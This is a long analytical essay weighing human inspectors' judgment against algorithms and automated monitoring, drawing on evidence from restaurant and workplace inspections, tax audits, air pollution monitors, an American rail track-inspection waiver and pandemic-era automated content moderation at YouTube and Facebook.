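Boston's restaurant inspectors did worse against algorithms than Gujarat's officers did against a lottery. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of choosing which restaurants to inspect: the inspectors' usual judgment, a simple algorithm that ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, and a more elaborate one that used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

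The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), reports that both algorithms were substantially better at predicting violations. Even the simple average, which a department could calculate in a spreadsheet, helped. This is evidence against the view that choosing which restaurants to inspect takes trained judgment.

The better predictions did not lead to better decisions, because the inspectors were free to ignore the rankings and often did. If they had been using tacit knowledge, their changes to the list should have led them to problems that the algorithm missed. Kim and colleagues found that the changes did not improve outcomes, though inspectors made them partly to serve other aims of their department. Inspectors commonly have this freedom. All 29 departments that Glaeser and colleagues interviewed for a 2022 draft left inspectors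 considerable authority over such decisions.

Restaurants may suit an algorithm unusually well. A city inspects them repeatedly and keeps the results, so most of what an inspector remembers about a kitchen's past is already in the file. Gujarat's board, by contrast, had visited many plants less than once a year and often left without taking a pollution sample.

However, the violations in a city's files depend on the inspector as well as the kitchen. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports Ibanez and Toffel's finding that inspectors cite 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, or about 12% fewer at the fifth than at the first. They also cited fewer violations in inspections likely to make them finish late. An algorithm that averages several visits will reduce this variation, unless the same restaurant is repeatedly inspected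 last in the day.

In *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho describes an experiment he ran with the health department for Seattle and King County. For about four months, a randomly chosen half of the food inspectors worked in pairs. Both members of a pair inspected the same restaurant together, wrote down the violations separately and then discussed the differences. They disagreed 60% of the time.

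The discussions led inspectors who took part to record 17% to 19% more violations than their colleagues on the inspections they later did alone, and differences between inspectors seemed to shrink. The department also used the disagreements to find parts of the code that needed clearer guidance. This is a cheap way to get some tacit knowledge into writing, but it requires at least two inspectors. The increase in recorded violations may only mean that the inspectors agreed to be stricter about violations that don't cause illness.

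### Random inspections as training data

According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had a Site-Specific Targeting programme that covered workplaces outside construction whose injury rates were typically two to four times the national average. OSHA chose some of these workplaces at random for inspection.

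Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. Random visits probably did more good here than in Gujarat because the lottery was already largely targeted, as it included only workplaces that had reported many injuries.

The researchers then used machine learning to predict how many injuries an inspection would prevent at each workplace. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces with the highest predictions. The random inspections made this calculation possible because they avoided the selective labels problem.

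The workplace with the most injuries is not always the best one to inspect. An inspector would do more good at a warehouse where a visit would prevent four of 20 serious injuries than at a foundry where it would prevent one of 30. But Johnson and colleagues found that inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many injuries as inspecting those where inspections prevent the most. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) applies similar reasoning to tax audits in Pakistan. Its algorithm considers the money an audit recovers immediately, the audit's effect on what the taxpayer pays in later years, and its cost.

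The OSHA study compared a model with an agency's rule and a lottery, neither of which used inspectors' hunches. It therefore doesn't show that algorithms choose better than inspectors, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The result was also calculated from past data, so nobody has observed what happens when inspectors follow the model's list.

### Two experiments with Senegal's tax officials

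Tax audits allow a more direct comparison of officials with an algorithm. In Senegal, tax inspectors selected half of the annual audit programme and a risk score selected the other half. The score counted inconsistencies and anomalies in a firm's tax declarations and in third-party data (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Ferreira, 2021, *How To Target Enforcement*). For example, a firm might score highly if customs records showed it importing more goods than its declared sales could account for.

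Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, report that audits chosen by the algorithm detected 47% less evasion than those chosen by officials and were less cost-effective. They also did not reduce corruption, although reducing it is a common reason for taking such choices away from officials. Before the results were in, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) had noted in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* that inspectors have private information about firms, but that the freedom to use it also lets them discriminate.

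Earlier analyses of the experiment were more favourable to the algorithm. The 2021 paper found that both methods uncovered similar rates of evasion, and that inspectors did better because they chose larger firms. A later summary by Brockmeyer reported similar amounts of evasion and said that the algorithm's audits were faster and took less labour. The size of the inspectors' advantage is therefore less certain than the latest figure suggests.

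The officials were also 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit if the algorithm had chosen it. According to Brockmeyer's summary, recorded differences between the firms cannot explain this. Officials may have known that some of these audits were hopeless, perhaps because the firm had closed or kept no usable books. They may equally have preferred the cases they had picked themselves. Only the first explanation would be evidence of valuable local knowledge, but both would lower the algorithm's results.

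The same tax administration then tried an algorithm on a different task, and this time the algorithm did better than the officials. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) studied a property tax census in Dakar covering more than 41,600 properties in 94 neighbourhoods. In half of the neighbourhoods, field officials estimated each property's rental value by judgment. In the other half, an algorithm calculated it from satellite images and features officials had recorded. The study compared the results with certified assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties.

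The algorithm reduced the average error by 45%. A second version, which used no information from the officials, reduced it by 56%, because the officials had entered some of the features incorrectly. Differences between officials accounted for 34% of the variation in the errors. The officials undervalued expensive properties so much that the effective tax rate would have been 1.7% on the most valuable fifth of properties and 3.8% on the least valuable fifth.

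Corruption could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers showed officials photographs of properties and asked for valuations in a setting where nobody could bribe them. The officials still undervalued expensive properties, which points to ignorance. They also valued the same property 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired. This resembles the sympathy that Chicago's building inspectors showed towards poor owners, but retired owners in Dakar did not have lower incomes or cheaper properties.

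Officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest fifth of properties, so Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving those properties to officials if the government especially wants to avoid overcharging poor owners. Officials also came closer to the algorithm's accuracy when they had met the owner or when the property was rented.

The algorithm's success also depended on human judgment, because it had learned from 4,916 valuations by the certified assessors, who had more training and better pay than the field officials. In effect, the tax office replaced its less skilled staff's judgment with a copy of more skilled people's judgment. The comparison could have favoured the algorithm unfairly, since assessors also supplied the benchmark. The researchers tested the algorithm on properties left out of its training, and also trained versions on values from their own surveys.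 These versions predicted less well but still beat the officials.

### Who should handle a case

Managers use knowledge about their own staff as well as about the firms they regulate. At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, team leaders used to decide which legal analyst processed each case against a polluting firm. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave some analysts lists of cases from an algorithm instead. The experiment followed 1,405 cases and 95 analysts.

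Analysts finished about 40% of cases on time when managers assigned them, and the rate was about 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm had data on how complex a case was and when it would expire, but not on which analysts wrote well or could cope with a tight deadline. The agency had also just hired dozens of temporary staff, and 34 of the analysts had not yet been hired when it ran the algorithm. Fines and appeals did not differ between the groups, so the faster work under the managers does not seem to have been worse.

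The algorithm also evened out the analysts' workloads, which may have slowed the fastest ones, so ignoring managers' knowledge may explain only part of the loss. A milder use of software, adding suggested completion dates to randomly chosen cases, did better. It raised timely completion by about 4 points, mostly for cases that managers had assigned.

Managers could probably say which analysts they trusted with a hard case, so in Collins's terms much of this knowledge is relational. An agency could ask them to score their staff and give the scores to the algorithm, but managers might be less frank in those scores than when they quietly hand a difficult file to someone else.

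### Why the results differ

The experiments asked officials to do different things and gave them opponents of very different quality.

| Decision | Made by | Compared with | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories to inspect, Gujarat | Regional officers | A lottery | Officers |
| Restaurants to inspect, Boston | Inspectors | Rankings based on past data | Rankings, for prediction only |
| Workplaces to inspect, US | A rule and a lottery | A model trained on random inspections | Model, in a calculation |
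| Firms to audit, Senegal | Tax inspectors | A risk score not trained on audit results | Tax inspectors |
| Property values, Dakar | Field officials | A model trained on expert valuations | Model |
| Cases for each analyst, Peru | Managers | A formula without data on analysts' skills | Managers |

Algorithms did best when they had learned from measurements of what they were meant to predict. Knebelmann and colleagues use this to explain why the two Senegalese experiments came out differently. The tax office could pay assessors to value a sample of properties in advance, but it could not find out in advance how much tax a sample of firms had evaded, so it based its risk score on international practice instead of local results. Brockmeyer and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately, probably because the available data did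 not contain enough of what made inspectors suspicious. The officials also differed in expertise. Knebelmann and colleagues describe the tax inspectors as highly skilled and the field officials as knowing little about property values.

Random selection is also a much weaker benchmark than a good model. Gujarat's officers did better than random selection, but nobody tested them against a ranking of plants by sector, size, past readings and complaints. The ranking might have done better than the officers, given how little of the variation in pollution they could see. A better test would mix plants chosen by officers, by a model and at random into one daily list, and send out teams who did not know how each plant had been chosen. Inspecting the random plants would show how many violations both the officers and the model had missed. The teams also could not single out the algorithm's cases and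 leave them undone, as officials in Senegal could.

Officials may also have pursued goals that the researchers did not measure. A Boston inspector who skips a high-ranked restaurant to visit one that has waited two years may find fewer violations, but city officials may want every kitchen to expect a visit eventually. Algorithms can neglect unmeasured goals. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* estimates that the US tax authority audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although its selection methods do not use race. Researchers who counted only the tax recovered would not have found this disparity.

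The same limit applies to new kinds of failure. Inspectors in Gujarat took samples and also reported on how a plant handled its waste and how well it kept its premises. The engineers who measured the experiment's results tested air and water for pollutants that already had legal limits. If an extra visit had uncovered a new way of hiding waste, the discovery would have shown up in the results only if one of those readings had changed.

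## Deployment records from factories, buildings and railways

Governments and companies already use instruments for some inspection work that people used to do, usually without a control group. Their records are harder to interpret than experiments, but they cover whole countries and show how people behave once they know what an instrument measures.

### China's air monitors

Chinese cities used to rely on local officials to report air pollution, and high figures could harm their careers. In the 2010s the central government automated the monitors and had them send readings directly to Beijing. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after the switch, which came on different days in different cities. Automating the monitors is unlikely to change actual pollution overnight, so a sudden jump in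 reported pollution suggests that the earlier figures were false.

Reported levels of PM10, particles less than 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, officials had been reporting 100 micrograms for every 135 in the air, or 26% too little. Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and those with dirtier air. People also searched online more for face masks and air filters after the switch, so some had probably gone without protection because of the false figures.

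Here automation took away officials' discretion over what to record, and the records improved. Automation also seems to have improved targeting. Axbard and Deng found in *Informed Enforcement* (2024) that after Chinese cities got new monitors, local officials took more action against firms and targeted heavy polluters better, and pollution fell. The effects were stronger where officials had less room to manipulate the data.

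### Gauze in the inlet

Some officials responded by interfering with the air that reached the monitors. In 2017, a court convicted officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton gauze into the inlets of monitoring stations. The next year, a court convicted 16 people in Linfen of interfering with six stations about a hundred times. A blocked inlet makes the air look clean. Software can catch this by comparing the station with its neighbours, but if officials block all the stations in a city, someone may have to inspect them in person.

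A polluter can also leave the monitor alone and pollute when it is off. Many American air monitors sample only every sixth day, on a schedule known in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air in monitored areas was dirtier on the days between samples. Continuous monitoring would remove this opportunity, but polluters could still move pollution somewhere else or switch to a pollutant that nobody measures.

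Satellite data have also cast doubt on chimney monitors. When China tightened its sulphur dioxide limits for coal power plants in 2014, the plants' own monitors recorded large falls in sulphur dioxide in the regions with the strictest limits. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) found that satellite measurements, which the plants could not control, did not confirm those falls.

### India's chimney monitors

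India has required its most polluting industries to install continuous monitors in their chimneys. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Surat, Gujarat, that helps separate the effect of having readings from the effect of using them. All 317 plants in the experiment had to install monitors. A random half joined a market in which they had to hold permits for the dust they emitted, while the rest stayed under the usual rules, with ordinary inspections and penalties.

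Plants in Gujarat's market for dust emissions emitted 20% to 30% less than plants outside it. Both groups had monitors, so the difference came from putting a price on the measured emissions. The monitors made the market possible, because inspectors visited too rarely to know how much dust each plant emitted over a year.

The monitors still depend on people. Most dust monitors measure dust indirectly, such as by how much light the smoke scatters, and technicians convert these readings into concentrations by comparing them with samples they take by hand. If a plant burns unusually clean fuel on the day of the comparison, its later readings may all be wrong. A plant could also switch off its monitor when emissions are high. American rules discourage this by requiring power plants to fill long gaps in their data with deliberately high estimates, so a broken monitor can cost the plant money.

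### Volkswagen on the road

Volkswagen passed official emissions tests for years with software that detected the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The laboratory instruments worked correctly throughout. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable equipment in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, and they published the results in 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit.

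The group that commissioned the tests had expected American diesels to do well, so the discovery did not come from an inspector's hunch. The researchers found a new kind of failure because they measured a familiar pollutant under conditions the official test left out. An agency can plan for such discoveries by occasionally checking a sensor's results with a different method that the inspected firm cannot predict.

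### Building inspection by phone and drone

City building departments have moved some inspections to video. The builder or homeowner walks around with a phone while an inspector watches and gives directions. Many American departments adopted this during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the National Fire Protection Association has since published a standard for it. After the January 2025 wildfires, Los Angeles County began piloting AI software that checks plans for rebuilt homes against parts of the local rules.

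In a video inspection, the builder holding the phone chooses where to point it. The inspector can ask the builder to turn left, but only if she already suspects that something is there. Bartram's inspectors in Chicago noticed many of their clues, such as half-open drapes or footprints in snow, on the way in. A phone also doesn't transmit smells, and the builder may have a reason to keep it away from a bad joint.

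New York City's Department of Buildings studied drones for inspecting façades and concluded in 2021 that they could support hands-on inspection but not replace it. An inspector can see cracks, as a drone's camera can, but can also tap a piece of stone to hear whether it has come loose. Automating plan review probably loses less tacit knowledge, because a human plan checker also sees only the drawings. Software should do better with rules about measurable things such as height than with rules about qualities such as sanitation.

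There is little evidence on what these methods miss. Departments can easily count the driving hours saved, but to count missed defects they would have to send a second inspector to a random sample of the buildings without telling her what the first one found. Video makes one check easier, since two inspectors can judge the same recording separately.

### What a track scanner measures

Railways provide the best-documented current example of automated monitoring replacing human inspectors. American track inspectors walk the line or drive slowly along it in a truck with rail wheels. Rules dating from 1971 generally require them to do this twice a week on busy track. In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads, a trade group, asked to cut these inspections to twice a month and add a monthly automated scan. In a letter of December 5, 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) instead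 allowed weekly inspections for five years.

The Federal Railroad Administration had been hesitant. Railroads began testing the idea in 2018, and an advisory group met 11 times to discuss the results but closed in March 2024 without agreement. In October 2024 the agency still described automated measurement as no substitute for visual inspection (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024). By then a federal appeals court had called its reasoning for one refusal "arbitrary and capricious", according to *Automated Track Inspection Goes National* by the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, which favours the technology.

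The scanner is a set of lasers and other sensors on a locomotive or railcar. It measures the track's geometry, which means the position of the rails. BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, has a system that takes measurements every foot while the locomotive pulls an ordinary train, according to Jefferies (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, the trade group's testimony to the Senate. The waiver's limits use six quantities:

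- gauge, the distance between the rails
- alignment, whether each rail runs where it should from side to side
- profile, whether each rail has dips or humps
- crosslevel, the difference in height between the two rails
- warp, how much that difference changes along the track
- the highest safe speed on each curve.

Federal rules sort track into classes, each with its own speed and geometry limits. On track where freight trains may run at 60 miles an hour, for example, the rails may be at most 57.5 inches apart. If the scanner measures 57.6 inches, the track has an ordinary defect and qualifies only for the next class down, which has a limit of 40 miles an hour. At 57.9 inches, it drops three classes, to a limit of 10 miles an hour. The agency calls a drop of two or more classes a multiclass defect.

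### The conditions for fewer inspections

A railroad may keep to one visual inspection a week only while it meets two limits:

ordinary and multiclass defects together ≤ 2.0 per 100 miles scanned

multiclass defects ≤ 0.1 per 100 miles scanned.

The railroad must calculate both rates by the Saturday after each scan. If either is too high, the railroad must return to the normal inspection schedule the following week and stay on it until the rates come down. The trade group had proposed requiring this only after a railroad missed its targets two months in a row.

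A trained person must review all the scanner's data. The reviewer can reject an obvious error, such as a sudden jump in gauge at a frog, the part of a switch where one rail crosses another. Every reading outside the limits counts as a defect unless the reviewer rejects it, and someone must then measure the track on site. The railroad must protect trains from a multiclass defect at once, and from any other defect within 24 hours. These time limits start only when the reviewer confirms the reading. The letter requires prompt review but doesn't specify a number of hours.

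The letter also forbids railroads from lowering the speed limit on bad track just before a scan and restoring it afterward without making repairs. The lower speed would put the track in a class with looser standards, so some defects would no longer count. The agency encourages railroads to slow trains down over bad track, but they must keep the restriction in place until they fix the track. They must also be able to produce repair records, and the agency may run its own scanning cars over the same track and compare the results.

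Whether a railroad meets the second limit depends heavily on how it groups its lines. A group with fewer than 1,000 scanned miles exceeds the limit with a single multiclass defect. According to BMWED, the union that represents track inspectors, Union Pacific divided 2,198 miles of track into ten groups, an average of 220 miles each. One multiclass defect in a single scan of such a group gives a rate of 0.45 per 100 miles. CSX put all 4,516 miles of its waiver track into one group, so it could find four multiclass defects in a full scan and still meet the limit.

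BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) calls it a warning sign that three Union Pacific routes exceeded the multiclass limit in the first month. With groups that small, one bad spot on each route may have been enough to exceed the limit. The same three spots in CSX's single group would not have restored any inspections.

### Two ways of counting defects

Each side can cite a lopsided count in its favour. The Association of American Railroads' *ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) says that in one test automated inspection found 200 times as many defects as visual inspection. The union replies that people find most of the defects, and that 74% of them are of kinds that only a person can detect. BMWED compiled these figures from the railroads' reports to the regulator:

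| Railroad and period | Defects found by inspectors | Defects found by scanners |
|---|---|---|
| BNSF's southern lines, first month under the waiver | 2,560 | 157 |
| Union Pacific, first month under the waiver | about 610 | 90 |
| CSX, April 2026, before the waiver | 252 | 60 |

The exact numbers are uncertain, as the union's June letter gives first-month totals of 3,573 and 454, which do not match the first two rows of the table. The two sides disagree mainly because they count different things. The railroads' most striking ratios concern geometry defects, while the union includes loose fasteners, rotten ties (the beams under the rails), blocked drains and everything else an inspector writes down.

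Human inspectors' and scanners' findings can overlap very little. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) reports that CSX's inspectors covered 56,989 miles in April and found no geometry defects, while its scanners covered 26,730 miles and found 60. Inspectors sent to check did not find 33% of the scanners' defects, but some of these may have been real. Leffler's *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* points out that a scanner measures track under the weight of a train, and weak track may spread only under that load.

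In BNSF's records from before its waiver began, the union counted at least 42 multiclass geometry defects found by inspectors and 10 found by scanners. Inspectors came more often, so they may have reached the worst spots first. They may also have checked switches and crossovers, some of which the monthly scan does not have to include.

A defect count also gives a loose bolt the same weight as a broken rail. Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) says that routine maintenance could safely deal with 96% of the defects inspectors found on its waiver routes, which is a fair objection to the union's totals. But the remaining 4% would still be about 24 of the first month's 610 defects, and a scanner that measures geometry might have missed many of them.

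### What inspectors know about their own track

The union's strongest argument comes from its safety director, Roy Morrison, who says in The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* that an inspector who is out twice a week knows his track so well that often "he'll spot a defect without even knowing what he's looking at yet". The inspector then gets out of the truck, takes measurements and works out what is wrong. Kahneman and Klein count a similar ability as a mark of expertise, and the measurements give the inspector quick feedback. The union also says that inspectors notice several small defects that could together derail a train, even if the machine would not register a problem.

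The railroads reply that geometry reveals other faults indirectly, because the rails move when ties rot or the stones under them shift, and the scanner measures the movement. This is a good argument about slow decay, but a weaker one about a cracked rail, which can stay in position until it breaks, or a tree that falls the day after a scan. The trade group accepts that people are better at checking vegetation, frogs and switches.

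The 2021 derailment of an Amtrak train on a curve near Joplin, Montana, which killed three people, supports both sides. According to FreightWaves' *NTSB*, federal investigators pointed to a mixture of worn rail, vertical movement, unstable ground and misalignment, the kind of combination the union describes. But human inspectors had not caught it. Daily Herald's *Investigators say poor track conditions caused deadly 2021 Empire Builder derailment* reports that an inspector's workload had probably kept him from walking that stretch. Trains (2023) adds that a scanner passing earlier that day could have identified the deteriorating track. The investigators recommended more human and automated inspection.

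Norfolk Southern says that when it reduced visual inspections in an 18-month test, even the defects its scanners could not detect became less of a problem, because inspectors had more time to look for them. The claim comes from a company that wanted the waiver, but it is plausible. If inspectors come every T days and have a chance p of noticing a particular defect on each visit, the average delay before they find it is

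delay = T × (1/p − 1/2).

Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of noticing a subtle defect on each visit. If they visit every 3.5 days, they take about 16 days on average to find it. Weekly visits would double this to about 32 days if nothing else changed. If the extra time let them inspect more carefully and raised their chance to 40%, the average delay would be 14 days.

This cannot work for obvious defects. If inspectors always notice a washed-out section of track, they find it after 1.75 days on average when they visit twice a week and after 3.5 days when they visit weekly, however careful they are. Norfolk Southern says it will still send inspectors out after storms and floods, which would cover some of these cases. Morrison's argument implies that fewer visits would lower p, because inspectors would know their track less well. Nobody has measured p before and after a cut in visits,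 so neither side can show which effect is larger.

### The first months

Union Pacific started on March 29, 2026, and BNSF's southern lines followed on April 5. CSX started on July 1, on lines that include most of its route along the Interstate 95 corridor, and Norfolk Southern started in August. CSX uses nine automated boxcars, two crewed measurement cars and one locomotive system. Its April scans gave about 0.22 defects per 100 miles, roughly a ninth of the limit, so the rate could rise several times over before CSX had to bring back any inspections.

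The railroads had also promised earlier detection of defects and fewer injuries, since inspectors would spend less time beside moving trains. The agency invited them to collect data on these benefits but did not require it, and CSX declined. Union Pacific says its scanners had found more than 200 geometry defects on waiver routes by September, five times as many as visual inspections alone. This supports the claim of earlier detection for geometry defects. The union says inspectors often found defects on track that a scanner had already passed over, but many of these may have been types the scanner cannot measure, or may have developed afterwards.

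It is unclear how far Union Pacific cut its inspections. The union says it has confirmation of a cut to once a week. The company says it inspects more often than the waiver requires, and that coverage rose from 17,000 miles of track in March to 29,000 in June. The old rules required two inspections a week, which would come to about 19,000 miles a month on the company's 2,198 waiver miles. If the company's figures refer to visual inspections of those routes, by June it was inspecting them more often than the old rules required.

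The same difficulty arises in Altoona, Pennsylvania, where Norfolk Southern trains derailed on August 11 and October 23, after the waiver took effect. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports the company's statement that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region. If so, the derailments cannot be blamed on a reduction, and a good record on track where inspections were not reduced would not show that a reduction is safe. The agency's letter makes this point and requires railroads to report how much they have reduced visual inspections.

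### Limits that count only what the scanner sees

The two limits used to decide whether visual inspections stay reduced apply only to geometry defects that the scanner finds. If weekly inspections let loose joints and rotten ties accumulate but the rails have not yet moved, both defect rates stay low and inspections stay reduced. Inspectors may also report fewer such joints and ties because they visit less often, which could look like an improvement.

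BNSF uses an AI camera system to find broken rails and other visible damage, and Jefferies says it found 1,900 defects on 160,000 miles of track in 2025. Such cameras can find some of the defects that geometry scanners miss. But their findings do not count towards either limit, so a railroad could find hundreds of broken rails this way without having to restore any inspections.

Derailments provide an outside check on the scanners. Railroads must report every derailment on waiver track within 24 hours, however small the damage, and later explain the cause of any that resulted from bad track. These reports can reveal failures that no scanner measures, but only after a train has left the rails, and the railroad itself analyzes the cause. The union counted three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver routes in little more than a month, whereas the company reported in September that none had been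 "track-caused". Both statements can be true, since a broken wheel or a driver's mistake can also derail a train.

Derailments are also too rare to give a quick answer. Suppose Union Pacific's waiver routes normally have one track-caused derailment a year. The chance of none between March 29 and September 8 would be 64%, and it would still be 41% if the waiver had doubled the risk. The absence of derailments in that period is therefore only weak evidence that the cut is safe. The Federal Railroad Administration's earlier *Report to Congress Track Inspection Test Program* (2021) noted that no derailments related to geometry had occurred on test track, but this covers only the type of defect the scanners measured. Several of the railroads in that program had also never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum.

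Monthly reports to the regulator must list the defects that inspectors find as well as those from scanners, and the regulator can pause a waiver if its own inspectors' findings differ too much from the railroad's. But no fixed number of rotten ties or loose joints triggers a return to twice-weekly inspections. The regulator could set such a threshold for the defects its inspectors find on randomly chosen stretches of track, some under the waiver and some not. BNSF also created a useful comparison by starting on its southern lines three months before its northern ones, although differences in weather and traffic would complicate it.

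Congress may end the trial first. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* would require visual inspections at least twice a week on main lines where freight trains may run at 40 miles an hour or more. A House committee adopted it by 35 votes to 31, according to AMPO's *Amendment Tracker BUILD America 250 Act* (2026). If it became law, railroads could still scan as often as they liked, but the regulator could no longer measure what inspectors had been finding on the second weekly inspection.

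## Deployment records from content moderation

American railroads are giving up one visual inspection a week, under conditions that took years to negotiate. YouTube and Facebook made a much faster change in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic led them to send most of their human reviewers home almost at once and let software decide on many more posts without human review. Both companies publish quarterly figures that cover the periods before, during and after the change.

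### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube normally uses software to flag possible violations and people to judge them. The company said in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that its reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter.

Without reviewers, nobody could sort the doubtful cases. If the software flags 1,000 videos and half of them break the rules, careful reviewers would remove about 500. Software alone can either remove all 1,000, including 500 that follow the rules, or leave them all up, including 500 violations. YouTube chose to remove more, and it knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

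YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The increase from the same quarter of 2019 was smaller, since YouTube removed almost 9 million videos then, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000.

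MyJoyOnline reported that appeals rose from 165,941 in the first quarter to 325,439 in the second. The share of appeals in which YouTube reversed its decision rose from 25% to 50%, so it restored about 161,000 videos in the second quarter, four times as many as in the first.

Those 161,000 videos were 1.4% of everything YouTube removed, compared with about 0.7% in the previous quarter. This is a minimum for the error rate, because owners appealed fewer than 3% of removals. They also had less reason than usual to appeal, since YouTube had stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for most removals that no person had reviewed. But the true rate was probably well below 50%, because people whose videos clearly broke the rules seldom appeal.

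By September, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the machines could not be as precise as people. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube removed twice as many videos after switch to AI moderation* quotes him as saying that human decisions "tend to be more nuanced", especially on hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. But he also defended the machines' speed. MyJoyOnline reported that more than half of the 11 million videos were removed before anyone had watched them.

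Two years later, YouTube removed 4.4 million videos in the same quarter (Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022* (2022)). Changes in what people uploaded may explain part of the fall. According to YouTube's help pages, a trained person still reviews most of the content that software flags before the company acts.

### What Facebook stopped removing

Facebook (now Meta) had the opposite problem in some categories. The table combines figures from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) and two reports by Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity: *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

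| Posts acted on (millions) | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

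Action against hate speech rose in the spring and stayed high as reviewers returned. The company had just extended its automation in several languages, including Arabic and Burmese, so better software probably explains most of the increase. Action against posts about suicide and self-injury on Instagram fell by almost 80% and then recovered completely, as one would expect if this work depended on people.

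Rosen explained that the dependence arises partly because a reviewer's decision on such a post also helps software find identical and nearly identical copies. If each decision led software to remove 50 copies, for example, losing 1,000 decisions would mean 50,000 fewer copies removed.

However, something besides the reviewers' absence also affected the figures. On Facebook itself, the number of suicide and self-injury posts acted on fell from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, even though reviewers were absent only for the last weeks of that quarter. The number then fell to 911,000.

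A fall in removals can also mean that people are posting harmful material less often. Facebook could normally check this by estimating prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. But that quarter it could not calculate prevalence for violent content or adult nudity, because it had prioritized removing content over measuring it. It also stopped handling most appeals. The company therefore lost much of its ability to measure mistakes when it was likely to be making more of them. Without waiting for appeals, it still restored 533,000 posts that it had removed under its terrorism rules, equal to about 6% of the posts it removed under those rules that quarter.

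People outside the companies noticed some of the mistakes. *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content* (Scott and Kayali, 2020) describes Syrian activists who lost scores of accounts overnight while documenting possible war crimes. In France, campaigners counted over 40% more hate speech on Twitter and found that the company had removed less than 12% of it.

The pandemic was a new situation, and a filter that Facebook had tuned to catch people profiteering from it mistakenly removed posts by volunteers who were sewing free masks for emergency workers, according to an account on Scripps News. A moderator who had been following the news would probably have seen the difference at once. Some pandemic rumours could be caught without this kind of understanding. Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* cites the claim that garlic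 kills the virus, which a machine could easily recognise in many countries.

Human moderators did not set a high standard either. Shortly before the pandemic, Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules. According to Gizmodo, the moderators removed only about half.

### Policy text in, judgment out

The systems tested in the spring of 2020 were classifiers, which are far more limited than today's language models. Developers typically trained each classifier on labelled posts for a single policy. The error rates from 2020 are therefore weak evidence of error rates in 2026.

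A language model can work directly from the written policy. The platform gives it the rule, the post and perhaps some context, such as the comment the post replies to. The model returns a judgment and can add a reason. Developers may also train it on past cases.

This makes changing a rule much faster. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would remove QAnon and Antifa content when it appeared together with signs of a threat (Meta, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*). A company might need thousands of newly labelled posts to teach a classifier such a rule. With a language model, staff could add the new wording to the instructions, check the results on a sample and apply the rule the same day.

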